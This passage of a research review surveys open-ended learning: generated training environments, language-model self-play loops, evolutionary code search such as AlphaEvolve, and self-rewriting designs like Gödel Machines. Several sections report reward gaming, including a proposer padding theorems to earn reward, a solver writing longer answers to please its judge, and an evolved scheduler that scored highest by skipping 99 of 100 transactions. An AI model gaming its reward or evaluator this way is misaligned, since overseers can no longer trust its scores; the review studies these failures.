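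Two other papers point to practical limits. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), Li, Tio and Varakantham argue that generating environments without end is impractical when the teacher can test the student only a limited number of times. Their teacher needs fewer tests because it works from a description of what the student can already do. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that a changing curriculum shifts the learner's training data, which already shifts as the learner's behaviour changes. In long runs, this additional shift could add to a network's loss of plasticity.

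### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

DeepMind tried the same approach on a much larger scale with AdA, which its Adaptive Agents Team described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Each task in AdA's environment, XLand 2.0, combines a world of ramps, walls and coloured objects with a game, which sets a goal and some rules about how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA often can't see the rules, so it has to experiment.

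The team prepared a pool of 25 billion tasks beforehand. The curriculum drew tasks from it at random, estimated AdA's regret on each and kept those with the highest estimates in an archive for training. AdA learned more from this archive than from random tasks, and the archived tasks grew more complex as AdA improved.

AdA learned a way of working out new tasks. Given several tries at an unfamiliar task, it tested combinations of objects until something worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. It did this using its memory of earlier tries, with no further training of its network. It improved with practice on more than 80% of 1,000 test tasks. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players. But the human players could solve a few that AdA couldn't, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely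 rare in XLand.

Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau after about a month to its limited tasks and network. They add that with ten times as much computation, AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended. The AdA team, however, reports that progress had slowed at every network size but had not fully levelled off. The team's experiments support Hughes and colleagues' explanation, since larger networks scored higher, as did agents trained on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. But these comparisons don't show how much longer a bigger system would have kept improving.

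The figure of 25 billion also overstates the variety. The team got it by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. AdA's main single-player run lasted 100 billion steps, and each try at a task takes at least 75, so AdA can have practised at most about 5% of the combinations. That was still enough to encounter each world and each game many times. XLand allows over 10⁴⁰ tasks, but they all use the same kinds of objects and rules.

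### Environments written as code

The obvious way to go beyond a fixed list of settings is to let the system write the environment's program. *OMNI-EPIC* does this with language models. One model proposes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and another writes Python code for the world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again up to five times. Another model checks that the task is interesting before an agent trains on it, and separate code then checks whether the agent has succeeded. If the agent hasn't succeeded, the system revises the task, for example by removing some obstacles.

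The longest run produced 200 tasks, but no agent trained on them because that would have taken too long. The researchers instead assumed that every task could be solved. Starting from three simple descriptions with no moving objects, the system generated tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. The researchers also did five short runs in which agents trained on the tasks. In one, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting.

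In the short runs, the number of new, interesting and solved tasks was still rising at the end. The researchers call this "a new high watermark", though they say they stopped when they could no longer afford to continue. A couple of dozen tasks is very little evidence about what happens later. The count also depends on the system's own checks. A language model judged whether each task was interesting, and code checked whether agents had succeeded. When 50 people assessed the agents' success, they agreed with the code only 72.7% of the time.

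Python can express any environment that a computer can simulate, so the search space is in principle unlimited. In these experiments, however, the code could only set up scenes in one physics simulator, and the main runs used a single robot with six possible actions. The language models that invented and judged the tasks learned from the results only through the examples in their prompts.

Several systems from 2026 also generate environments as code. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) argue that earlier methods tended to discover isolated behaviours instead of building steadily on what an agent could do. Their system writes variations of the game Craftax meant to bridge the gaps between an agent's present skills and harder ones. It can alter the game's code, but the aim is still for the agent to get better at Craftax.

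Others use generated environments to train language-model agents for office and programming work. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated applications, backed by databases, in which agents practise using software tools. For the language model *GLM-5* (2026), developers built more than 10,000 programming environments, each with an automatic check, from problems reported in real software. Both collections are large, but neither is evidence that a system can keep inventing new environments, and the second relied on people to supply the problems.

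### Worlds that a model has learned to generate

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a world model that people or agents can explore. It generates a photorealistic place from a description or a first image, then updates the view as the user presses keys and moves the mouse. Nobody has to write code for the place's shapes or physics.

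*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) tested an agent in these worlds. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of the Gemini language model that the team trained to play video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It had learned only in games and research simulators, but it could find its way to particular places in Genie 3's streets and landscapes. The team judged this from examples and did not report success rates.

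SIMA 2 can also improve without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggests tasks that look achievable, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. Over successive rounds, its scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set that included gathering berries and putting out a campfire. On some tasks it scored higher than human players.

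The team also had SIMA 2 improve itself in Genie 3 worlds, and suggests that such an agent could "continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". The ASKA test can't support that, because the researchers fixed the list of tasks to measure improvement separately from the invention of tasks. The scores are also a somewhat doubtful measure of skill, because SIMA 2 trained to get high scores from the same Gemini scorer that measured its progress. Part of the gain could come from learning what that scorer rates highly. The team had checked the scoring instructions against human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

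Generated video can also get the state of an environment wrong. An ordinary game stores whether a door is locked, but a world model has to predict this from what has happened so far. *Agent World Model* uses code partly because it keeps the state of an environment consistent. A world model can show far more varied scenes than a simulator with a fixed set of objects, but an agent that trains in it may learn the model's mistakes as if they were facts.

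In ASKA and the Genie 3 worlds, the agent changed while the model that scored it stayed the same. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a system that trains the agent and the scoring model together and adjusts task difficulty using feedback from both. A scorer that improves along with the agent might detect successes that a fixed one would miss. But a rising score would no longer be enough to show that the agent was improving, because the scorer might be giving higher scores for the same performance.

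## Can language models keep improving by setting themselves problems?

A program that learns Go by self-play doesn't need anyone to design its training tasks, because its opponent supplies them. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero, announced the next year, used no human games. It started with the rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess) and played random moves at first. At each move it searched ahead using a neural network. Training taught the network to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win, which made the next search better.

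An opponent of equal strength is useful because the result is uncertain. The result of a game carries one bit of information if each side wins half the time, but only about 0.08 bits on average if the program wins 99% of its games. A program that plays itself stays near even odds however strong it becomes.

The rules determine who has won, so the program can't raise its score by fooling a judge. But they also limit it to getting better at that one game. Go has a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists, and a program that reached it could not improve any further.

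### A proposer, a solver and a verifier

Most questions people ask a language model involve no opponent, so the difficulty has to come from the question. In the language-model version of self-play, a *proposer* writes problems, a *solver* attempts them, and a *verifier* checks the answers. One model can play all three roles, or an ordinary program can be the verifier.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python as the verifier and a single model as both proposer and solver. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. A typical training round has five steps:

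1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems from an archive and writes a different program, with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the problem.
3. The solver makes several attempts. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.
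4. Python checks each attempt. The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on how many attempts succeeded.
5. Training adjusts the model so that whatever earned high rewards in either role becomes more likely.

If *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded, then

proposer's reward = 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt failed

A problem that every attempt solves also earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues say that this reward scheme favours problems of moderate difficulty, but among problems solved at least once, the hardest earn the most. A problem solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, and one solved five times earns 0.5. The risk that every attempt will fail, which earns nothing, discourages the proposer from setting problems that are too hard. If each of ten attempts has a probability *p* of succeeding, the average reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is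 highest when *p* is about 0.23.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. From there, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code. The "zero" in the title refers only to new training problems; the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. When the starting model was Llama 3.1, the gain was only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

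Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python. Their solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If *p̂* is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer earns

1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. In each round the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. After three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But with further training it got worse, as did every other size of model that Huang and colleagues tried.

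### When the solver marks its own work

One possible cause is wrong answers in the training data. If the solver usually makes the same mistake on a question, the vote will label the mistake as correct and training will reinforce it. R-Zero also selects questions on which the solver's answers vary, so the label may match only three answers out of ten.

The limits on agreement are partly a defence against this, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly worded. When Huang and colleagues trained on questions at every level of agreement, the average score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

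Correct labels don't solve the whole problem. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean, which accepts only valid proofs, but the proposer still went wrong.

### Problems that are hard for the wrong reasons

Bailey and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove, mostly adapted from existing collections of mathematics problems. For each theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one for practice. The proposer received a higher reward for practice theorems that the solver proved only occasionally.

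After a few million proof attempts, the proposer had found an easy way to earn this reward. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Such a theorem is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can make an easy theorem harder to prove by adding irrelevant parts. The solver had more problems to train on than before, but they helped it less with the original theorems.

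To fix this, the researchers added a *guide*, a copy of the starting model that scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied the proposer's reward by this score. With the guide, the practice theorems stayed about as short and simple as the originals. After 200 rounds, the solver had proved more of the theorems than a model almost 100 times its size proved with four attempts at each.

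The guide made a modest difference. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The curve they used always levels off, so the fit can't show whether a ceiling exists. The researchers also influenced the guide's judgements by reading the practice problems from a long test run and revising its instructions to penalise the flaws they noticed.

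A fixed proposer can't learn bad habits, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that such a proposer wrote. The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. With one common training method, the solver became so predictable that it proved each theorem either every time or never, and the proposer earned no reward in either case.

### The same skill in different words

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it misses questions repeated in a later round and questions that need the same method but describe a different situation. For example, finding the number of chickens and rabbits from the total number of heads and legs takes the same algebra as finding the number of cars and motorcycles from the total number of vehicles and wheels.

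Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to similar ones from earlier rounds. The share judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as the penalty for repetition fell. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to a peak of 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

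Li and colleagues changed how questions are compared. Their system translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, replacing specifics such as chickens with generic variables. It then compares the program with those for all earlier questions and penalises the proposer if the new one is too similar. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training to reduce forgetting. With these changes, the model reached 52.6 after five rounds and was still improving when the run ended. Most new questions were still repeats, though the share fell from 59% to 53%.

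Five rounds is a short run. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six existing methods, including R-Diverse, for 15 rounds. Every method improved, levelled off and then declined.

### More text but less to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that in all these failures the loop keeps producing training data, but the data don't contain more for the model to learn. To measure this, they used epiplexity, the amount of structure that a limited observer can find in data. In a small experiment modelled on Absolute Zero, epiplexity fluctuated widely from round to round instead of rising. They warn that the measure is new and that some of the structure it detects may be useless for the task.

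Wang and colleagues, a separate team, used a simpler measure. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then tested how well it predicted the next round's. If *L* is its average prediction loss, then

gain in round *t* = *L*(text from round *t*) − *L*(text from round *t* − 1)

where the small model has trained only on round *t* − 1. A gain near zero means that the new text looks much like the old.

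In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain fell to zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4. The researchers then had the solver answer each of 500 test problems eight times:

| Round | Accuracy on a single attempt | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
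| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The solver was losing alternative methods as well as accuracy. Wang and colleagues argue that once a round contains nothing new, more training only pushes the model further towards the answers it already gives most often.

Despite its name, the "learnable information gain" measure mostly detects novelty. A round full of random characters would score highly but teach the solver nothing. The measure did work as a warning in these runs, falling one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

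The proposed remedy gives more weight to unfamiliar material and stops training after two rounds with little gain. It raised the final mathematics score from 50.2 to 53.6, with about two-thirds of the improvement coming from stopping early. This avoids the decline but doesn't make the learning last longer.

### Larger models and outside documents

A larger model can delay the decline. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, while one with 4 billion improved for three. An 8-billion-parameter model tested by Li and colleagues also declined after its peak, but only from 54.7 to 53.1 by the fifth round. Absolute Zero also improved larger models more, by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

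Liu and colleagues suggest enlarging the model during the run, so that it has room for what the loop discovers. They haven't tested this. In their small experiment, larger solvers found more structure in the same data up to a certain size. Beyond that size, solvers found less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

Another option is to add problems from outside the system. When self-play stopped helping, Wang and colleagues added existing problems that resembled the ones the solver was getting wrong. This raised the score by another 2.1 points, to 55.7.

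*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia articles to extend self-play to tasks with no single right answer, such as writing summaries and plans. The proposer reads an article and sets a task based on it. The solver doesn't see the article but can search for information. The judge, a fixed copy of the starting model, reads the article and lists what a good answer should contain, which can include facts the solver has to find. It then grades the solver's answers against this list.

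Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained between 5.4 and 10.4 points over three rounds, about as much as they gained from training on 9,000 tasks that people had collected. In a test with one of the models, the solver gained another 3.4 points after the first round when the proposer also kept learning, but only 0.8 with a fixed proposer, whose tasks soon became too easy.

Kwan and colleagues needed two safeguards, and removing either left the model worse than it had been before training. Without a check that tasks were specific and based on the article, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks. Without a length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to prefer them.

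### A judge that learns

The SCOPE runs were still improving after three rounds, but a fixed judge may stop being useful at about that point. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared a system with a fixed judge to one whose judge trains alongside the proposer and solver. The two versions improved together for about three rounds. Then the fixed-judge version levelled off, while the version with the trained judge was still improving at round ten. The trained-judge version finished 1.7 points ahead on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points ahead on open-ended ones.

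A judge that learned from its own ratings could reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead gave the judge pairs of answers in which they expected one to be better because of how the models had produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, since only the solver had trained to answer well. In others, the solver did a task in parts, and the combined answer should be better than its attempt at the whole task at once.

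These expectations were often wrong. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, compare the answers. The combined answer won only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, but later won about 70% to 80%. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% by the end. The judge improved despite the mislabelled pairs, but it had started as a reward model, a model already trained to rate answers, so the loop still relied partly on outside judgement.

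### Is there a ceiling?

Bailey and colleagues say that nothing in principle limits how much a model can learn from self-play. There will always be more programs to write and theorems to prove, and Python or Lean can check even those no person has thought of. On this view, the plateaus come from badly designed rewards and training methods, which researchers can fix.

Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop is limited by the information already in it, so a system must seek information from outside to keep improving. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and conclude that self-improvement has been strongest where the verifier is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's assessment of its own work lowest.

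AlphaZero reached superhuman play in a closed loop. Liu and colleagues accept that computation can make previously unlearnable information learnable, so their argument doesn't show that a closed loop must stop improving at any particular level. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a loop tends to go wrong when its only check is the solver's own judgment. A proof checker provides an independent check even if the system never reads another document.

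But a proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Bailey and colleagues tested a version in which the proposer saw none of the original theorems and had no guide. The proposer wrote plenty of valid, difficult problems, but practising on them improved the solver's performance on the original theorems no more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The solver may have improved at other kinds of mathematics, which the experiment didn't measure.

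Unlimited self-play would also require a model that can keep growing, because a fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount of information. None of these experiments enlarged a model during training, and the largest model trained had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Larger models might keep learning for much longer.

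## Do language-model loops keep producing new things when left running?

Self-play on problems that a model sets itself changes the model's weights. A loop can also run with fixed weights if each output becomes part of the model's next input. The model then learns nothing, so results can accumulate only in the text or in an archive. The simplest such loops don't score outputs, and only the model's tendencies and instructions steer them.

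### Models talking to each other

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or roles. Each copy could see recent messages and retrieve older ones from memory. The researchers ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

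Kong and colleagues tracked meaning with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every ten rounds with the first ten, on a scale where 0 means identical in meaning and values near 1 mean unrelated. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten, although the models had kept using new words. They call this *semantic collapse*.

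On the same scale, human discussions on Reddit with the same topics and length moved 0.14 further from their starting points than the models' conversations did.

The conversations did narrow, but "collapse" may be too strong a word because they seem to have been narrow almost from the beginning. A separate measure of how many different meanings appear in a fixed amount of text fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds, whereas people scored 0.31 higher than the models on a similar measure. The people on Reddit could also bring in news and experiences from outside, while the models' only new input was each other's output.

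Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including different personalities, mixed groups of models and random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably widened the range of coherent conversation. One remedy was to raise the *temperature*, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. Going from the lowest setting to the highest gave one model, Phi-4, a vocabulary 36 times larger, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated different nonsense.

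The same levelling off occurred when a single model talked to itself, so a partner that agrees too readily can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues suspect that the text already in a conversation makes similar text more likely. In a small Llama model, they found that parts of the network that copy earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on.

They compare these conversations to Turing's subcritical pile, in which a disturbance dies away. The comparison fits what they observed, but observing models that have no task is a weak test of what models could do with a hard problem to discuss.

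### Changing a program 300 times

Loops that rewrite programs can get stuck too. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked a model to change a short program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They kept every valid program, good or bad, to see where the changes would lead without selection.

The programs steered a simulated agent around a grid. One program might tell the agent to turn left if a wall was ahead and otherwise to move forward. Replacing "left" with "right" gives a new program with the same *skeleton*, the structure that remains when we ignore details such as directions.

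The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to run 150 chains, one for each pairing of 50 instruction wordings with three starting programs. In most chains, new programs became rare after 50 to 100 steps. The median chain visited only about 10 skeletons. The researchers then ran four of the instructions 30 times each. The table gives the averages for these runs and for an older method that replaces a random part of the program with random code.

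| How the program changed | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement, without a language model | about 270 | about 143 |

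The three instructions with low counts all ask for modest changes, so the low counts partly reflect the model following instructions. Many small changes could still have added up to a large one, but chains often went back and forth between two programs. The model received only the current program, so it could not check whether its change recreated the previous one.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on went 300 steps without repeating a program. Each model ran only one chain per instruction, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but the GPT-5 Mini result shows that a chain of this length doesn't have to stall. Gurkan and colleagues examined only the programs' structure, not how well they steered the agent.

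### Attractors

Two programs that keep leading back to each other form an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a process tends to settle into and return to after a small disturbance. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is the attractor. The inside of the bowl is its *basin*, the set of starting points that lead there.

A loop's instruction can affect whether it settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) started two loops from the same sentence, about music connecting people across cultures, and ran each for 50 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. The first loop's instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. Each new sentence was very similar to the one before, scoring 0.82 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. After about 20 steps, the sentences'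 meanings stayed within a narrow range.

The loop never settled under the second instruction, which was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarity between neighbouring sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the first sentence was mostly below 0.2.

Neither result is very surprising given the instructions. The second loop shows that a model's output can wander for 50 steps, but it is a poor example of exploration because each sentence kept little of the previous one and nothing built up.

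*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured how much inserted text it takes to change where a settled loop ends up. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini in 30-step loops that added each output to a growing transcript. Kaplanski inserted text that looked like a natural continuation, then compared the ending with that of an undisturbed run from the same prompt. About 40 tokens, or 30 words, were enough to make the endings differ in half of the runs. But two undisturbed runs already ended differently 35% of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

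Whether the push had a lasting effect depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left just 36% of runs outside their original region at the end, because the inserted text had usually dropped out of the transcript by then. When the loop kept everything, 400 tokens displaced about half of the runs and 1,500 tokens displaced 75% to 80%. It took roughly 1,500 tokens for half of the runs to stay in the region where the push had sent them.

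### A society that writes things down

A written record can preserve a new idea for longer than any one agent's memory. In *TerraLingua*, agents live on a grid for at most 100 steps and die sooner if they run out of energy. They can eat, talk, reproduce, share or steal energy, and leave notes that others can read and edit. *TerraLingua* ran five simulations under each of eight sets of conditions. Each simulation began with 20 agents and lasted for 3,000 steps or until all the agents had died.

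The notes and the customs they recorded kept changing. Early notes were mostly greetings and the locations of food. Others set out plans, divided up territory or invited contributions to a shared wiki. Around step 2,600 of one run, notes appeared ordering everyone to report to a command hub. Manifestos for independence appeared in response, and by step 2,790 a new note threatened "destruction" for unauthorised collaboration.

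The AI Anthropologist, the language model that interprets the records, also traced which notes had influenced later ones. Under the standard conditions, the longest chain of influence in a run averaged 175 notes. But most notes repeated earlier ones, and the AI Anthropologist scored them 0 out of 5 for novelty. Only about 0.4% scored above 3. Early notes have an advantage because there is little to compare them with. For example, "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at step 0. These figures cover whole runs, so they don't show whether new ideas were still appearing near the end.

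In one variation, agents could write notes but not read them. Their societies lasted longer, an average of 2,251 steps compared with 1,671, but the lines of descent stayed shallow. This is good evidence that the archive let the agents build on earlier work.

With plentiful food, about 1.6% of notes scored above 3, yet the longest line of descent averaged only 102 notes. The researchers conclude that novelty doesn't guarantee accumulation. This is true in general, but their comparison is weak evidence for it because the societies with plentiful food lasted only 419 steps on average. A larger share of their notes were therefore early ones, and they had less time to build long lines of descent.

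### Adding a test: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A note in TerraLingua could influence others without being correct. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, add an evaluator that scores every artifact. A person describes the goal, writes a simple starting program and supplies the evaluator. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Pick some of the better programs from the archive.
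2. Show them to a language model and ask for a changed version.
3. Run the new program.
4. Score the result with the evaluator.
5. Store the program if it scores well enough.

A search that kept only the highest-scoring programs could soon fill its archive with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve therefore uses methods such as MAP-Elites or separate populations called "islands" to preserve variety, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

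One of AlphaEvolve's best-known discoveries is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. Volker Strassen's method from 1969 multiplies 2 × 2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels handles a 4 × 4 grid with 7 × 7 = 49.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of samples from a language model, while FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples.

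For most of the problems, the programs searched for a solution instead of describing one directly. Each program started from the best solution so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that made broad changes tended to do well early on, while those that made fine adjustments did better later.

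More recent results are mostly practical. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing data, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. In a power-grid problem, it raised the share of cases in which another model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also improved bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. The company chose which successes to report, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails.

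Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Several open-source systems now work similarly. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### When the gains run out

These systems can stall as well. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematics and programming-contest problems, with 100 iterations per run. In a typical run, the best program appeared about halfway through on the contest problems and three-quarters of the way through on the mathematics. That program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most of the other attempts did not lead to it.

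About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A repeated line doesn't always mean a repeated idea, but the pattern resembles the mutation chains that went back and forth.

Many of the later gains in mathematics also needed no new idea. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical constants, using a standard optimiser with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

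If a run has levelled off, it may be better to start again. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each pairing of system and task. They then calculated how well different numbers and lengths of run would have done. On a task of assigning work to the computers that serve language models, they compared ways to divide a tenth of the full iteration budget among runs. EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

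The number of runs could even change which system looked best. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud computers, EvoX ranked last when each system had one run, but first when each was judged by its best of forty runs. Researchers in this field often compare systems using one run each, so they can misidentify the best one.

An open-ended system should build on its discoveries, so one long run should reach artifacts that many short runs, each started from scratch, could not. EvoX's results fit that pattern on this budget, and OpenEvolve's do not. But all the runs used one small model, GPT-5 mini, and 200 iterations is a short run.

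### What a score adds and what it leaves out

An evaluator determines which changes the loop keeps. It can also supply information the model didn't have, because running a program shows what it does. But AlphaEvolve has both an evaluator and an archive, and the mutation chains had neither. TerraLingua had an archive but no score, and its agents still built on each other's notes. A cleaner test for separating the two effects would keep AlphaEvolve's archive but choose the parents at random.

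The score also limits the search. If AlphaEvolve has to pack circles into a square, it won't explore prime numbers, however interesting they might be. Once it finds the best possible packing, it can't improve its score any further. Georgiev and colleagues also found that it sometimes did poorly when the score didn't rise smoothly enough to guide the search.

People have to provide a suitable score, and the effort varies. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

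More variety doesn't necessarily bring higher scores. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks, such as finding short routes between cities. Each search ran for 30 generations of ten new candidates. The models that produced the most novel candidates did no better than the others. The best models frequently made small improvements to the candidates in their prompts. Novelty helped only when the search stayed close to solutions that were already good.

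Most new records came in the early generations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether novelty would have helped in a longer search. It also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Georgiev and colleagues found that occasionally using a cheaper, weaker model could improve a search, perhaps because it suggested different approaches. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a strong model's suggestions with those of a model less able to make improvements, the results generally got worse.

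Researchers therefore need to measure variety and usefulness separately, and a score may not measure usefulness either. In one task that Oved and colleagues used, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finished quickly. The highest score was more than four times any earlier result, but the program that earned it scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The evaluator did not check for skipped transactions.

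## Can a system rewrite the algorithm it started with?

AlphaEvolve improves the programs that people give it, but it doesn't edit its own code. A self-rewriting system also edits the code that does the editing, so getting better at programming could help it make further improvements. A bad edit could also damage the code it needs to repair itself, so the system needs a way to decide which edits to keep.

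### Proof before every change

The most cautious policy is to accept only edits that are provably good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the machine's *utility*, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher comes up with a rewrite and tries to prove that

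utility of rewriting now > utility of keeping the present code

If it succeeds, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher along with everything else.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the searcher might find later, because keeping the present code means continuing to search. A proof therefore shows that making the change now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal", but the machine may not end up with the best possible program, since it can't change its code without finding a proof.

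Some proofs might be easy. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take almost no time to install. The machine could prove that the rewrite was worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly, because it only has to show which is larger.

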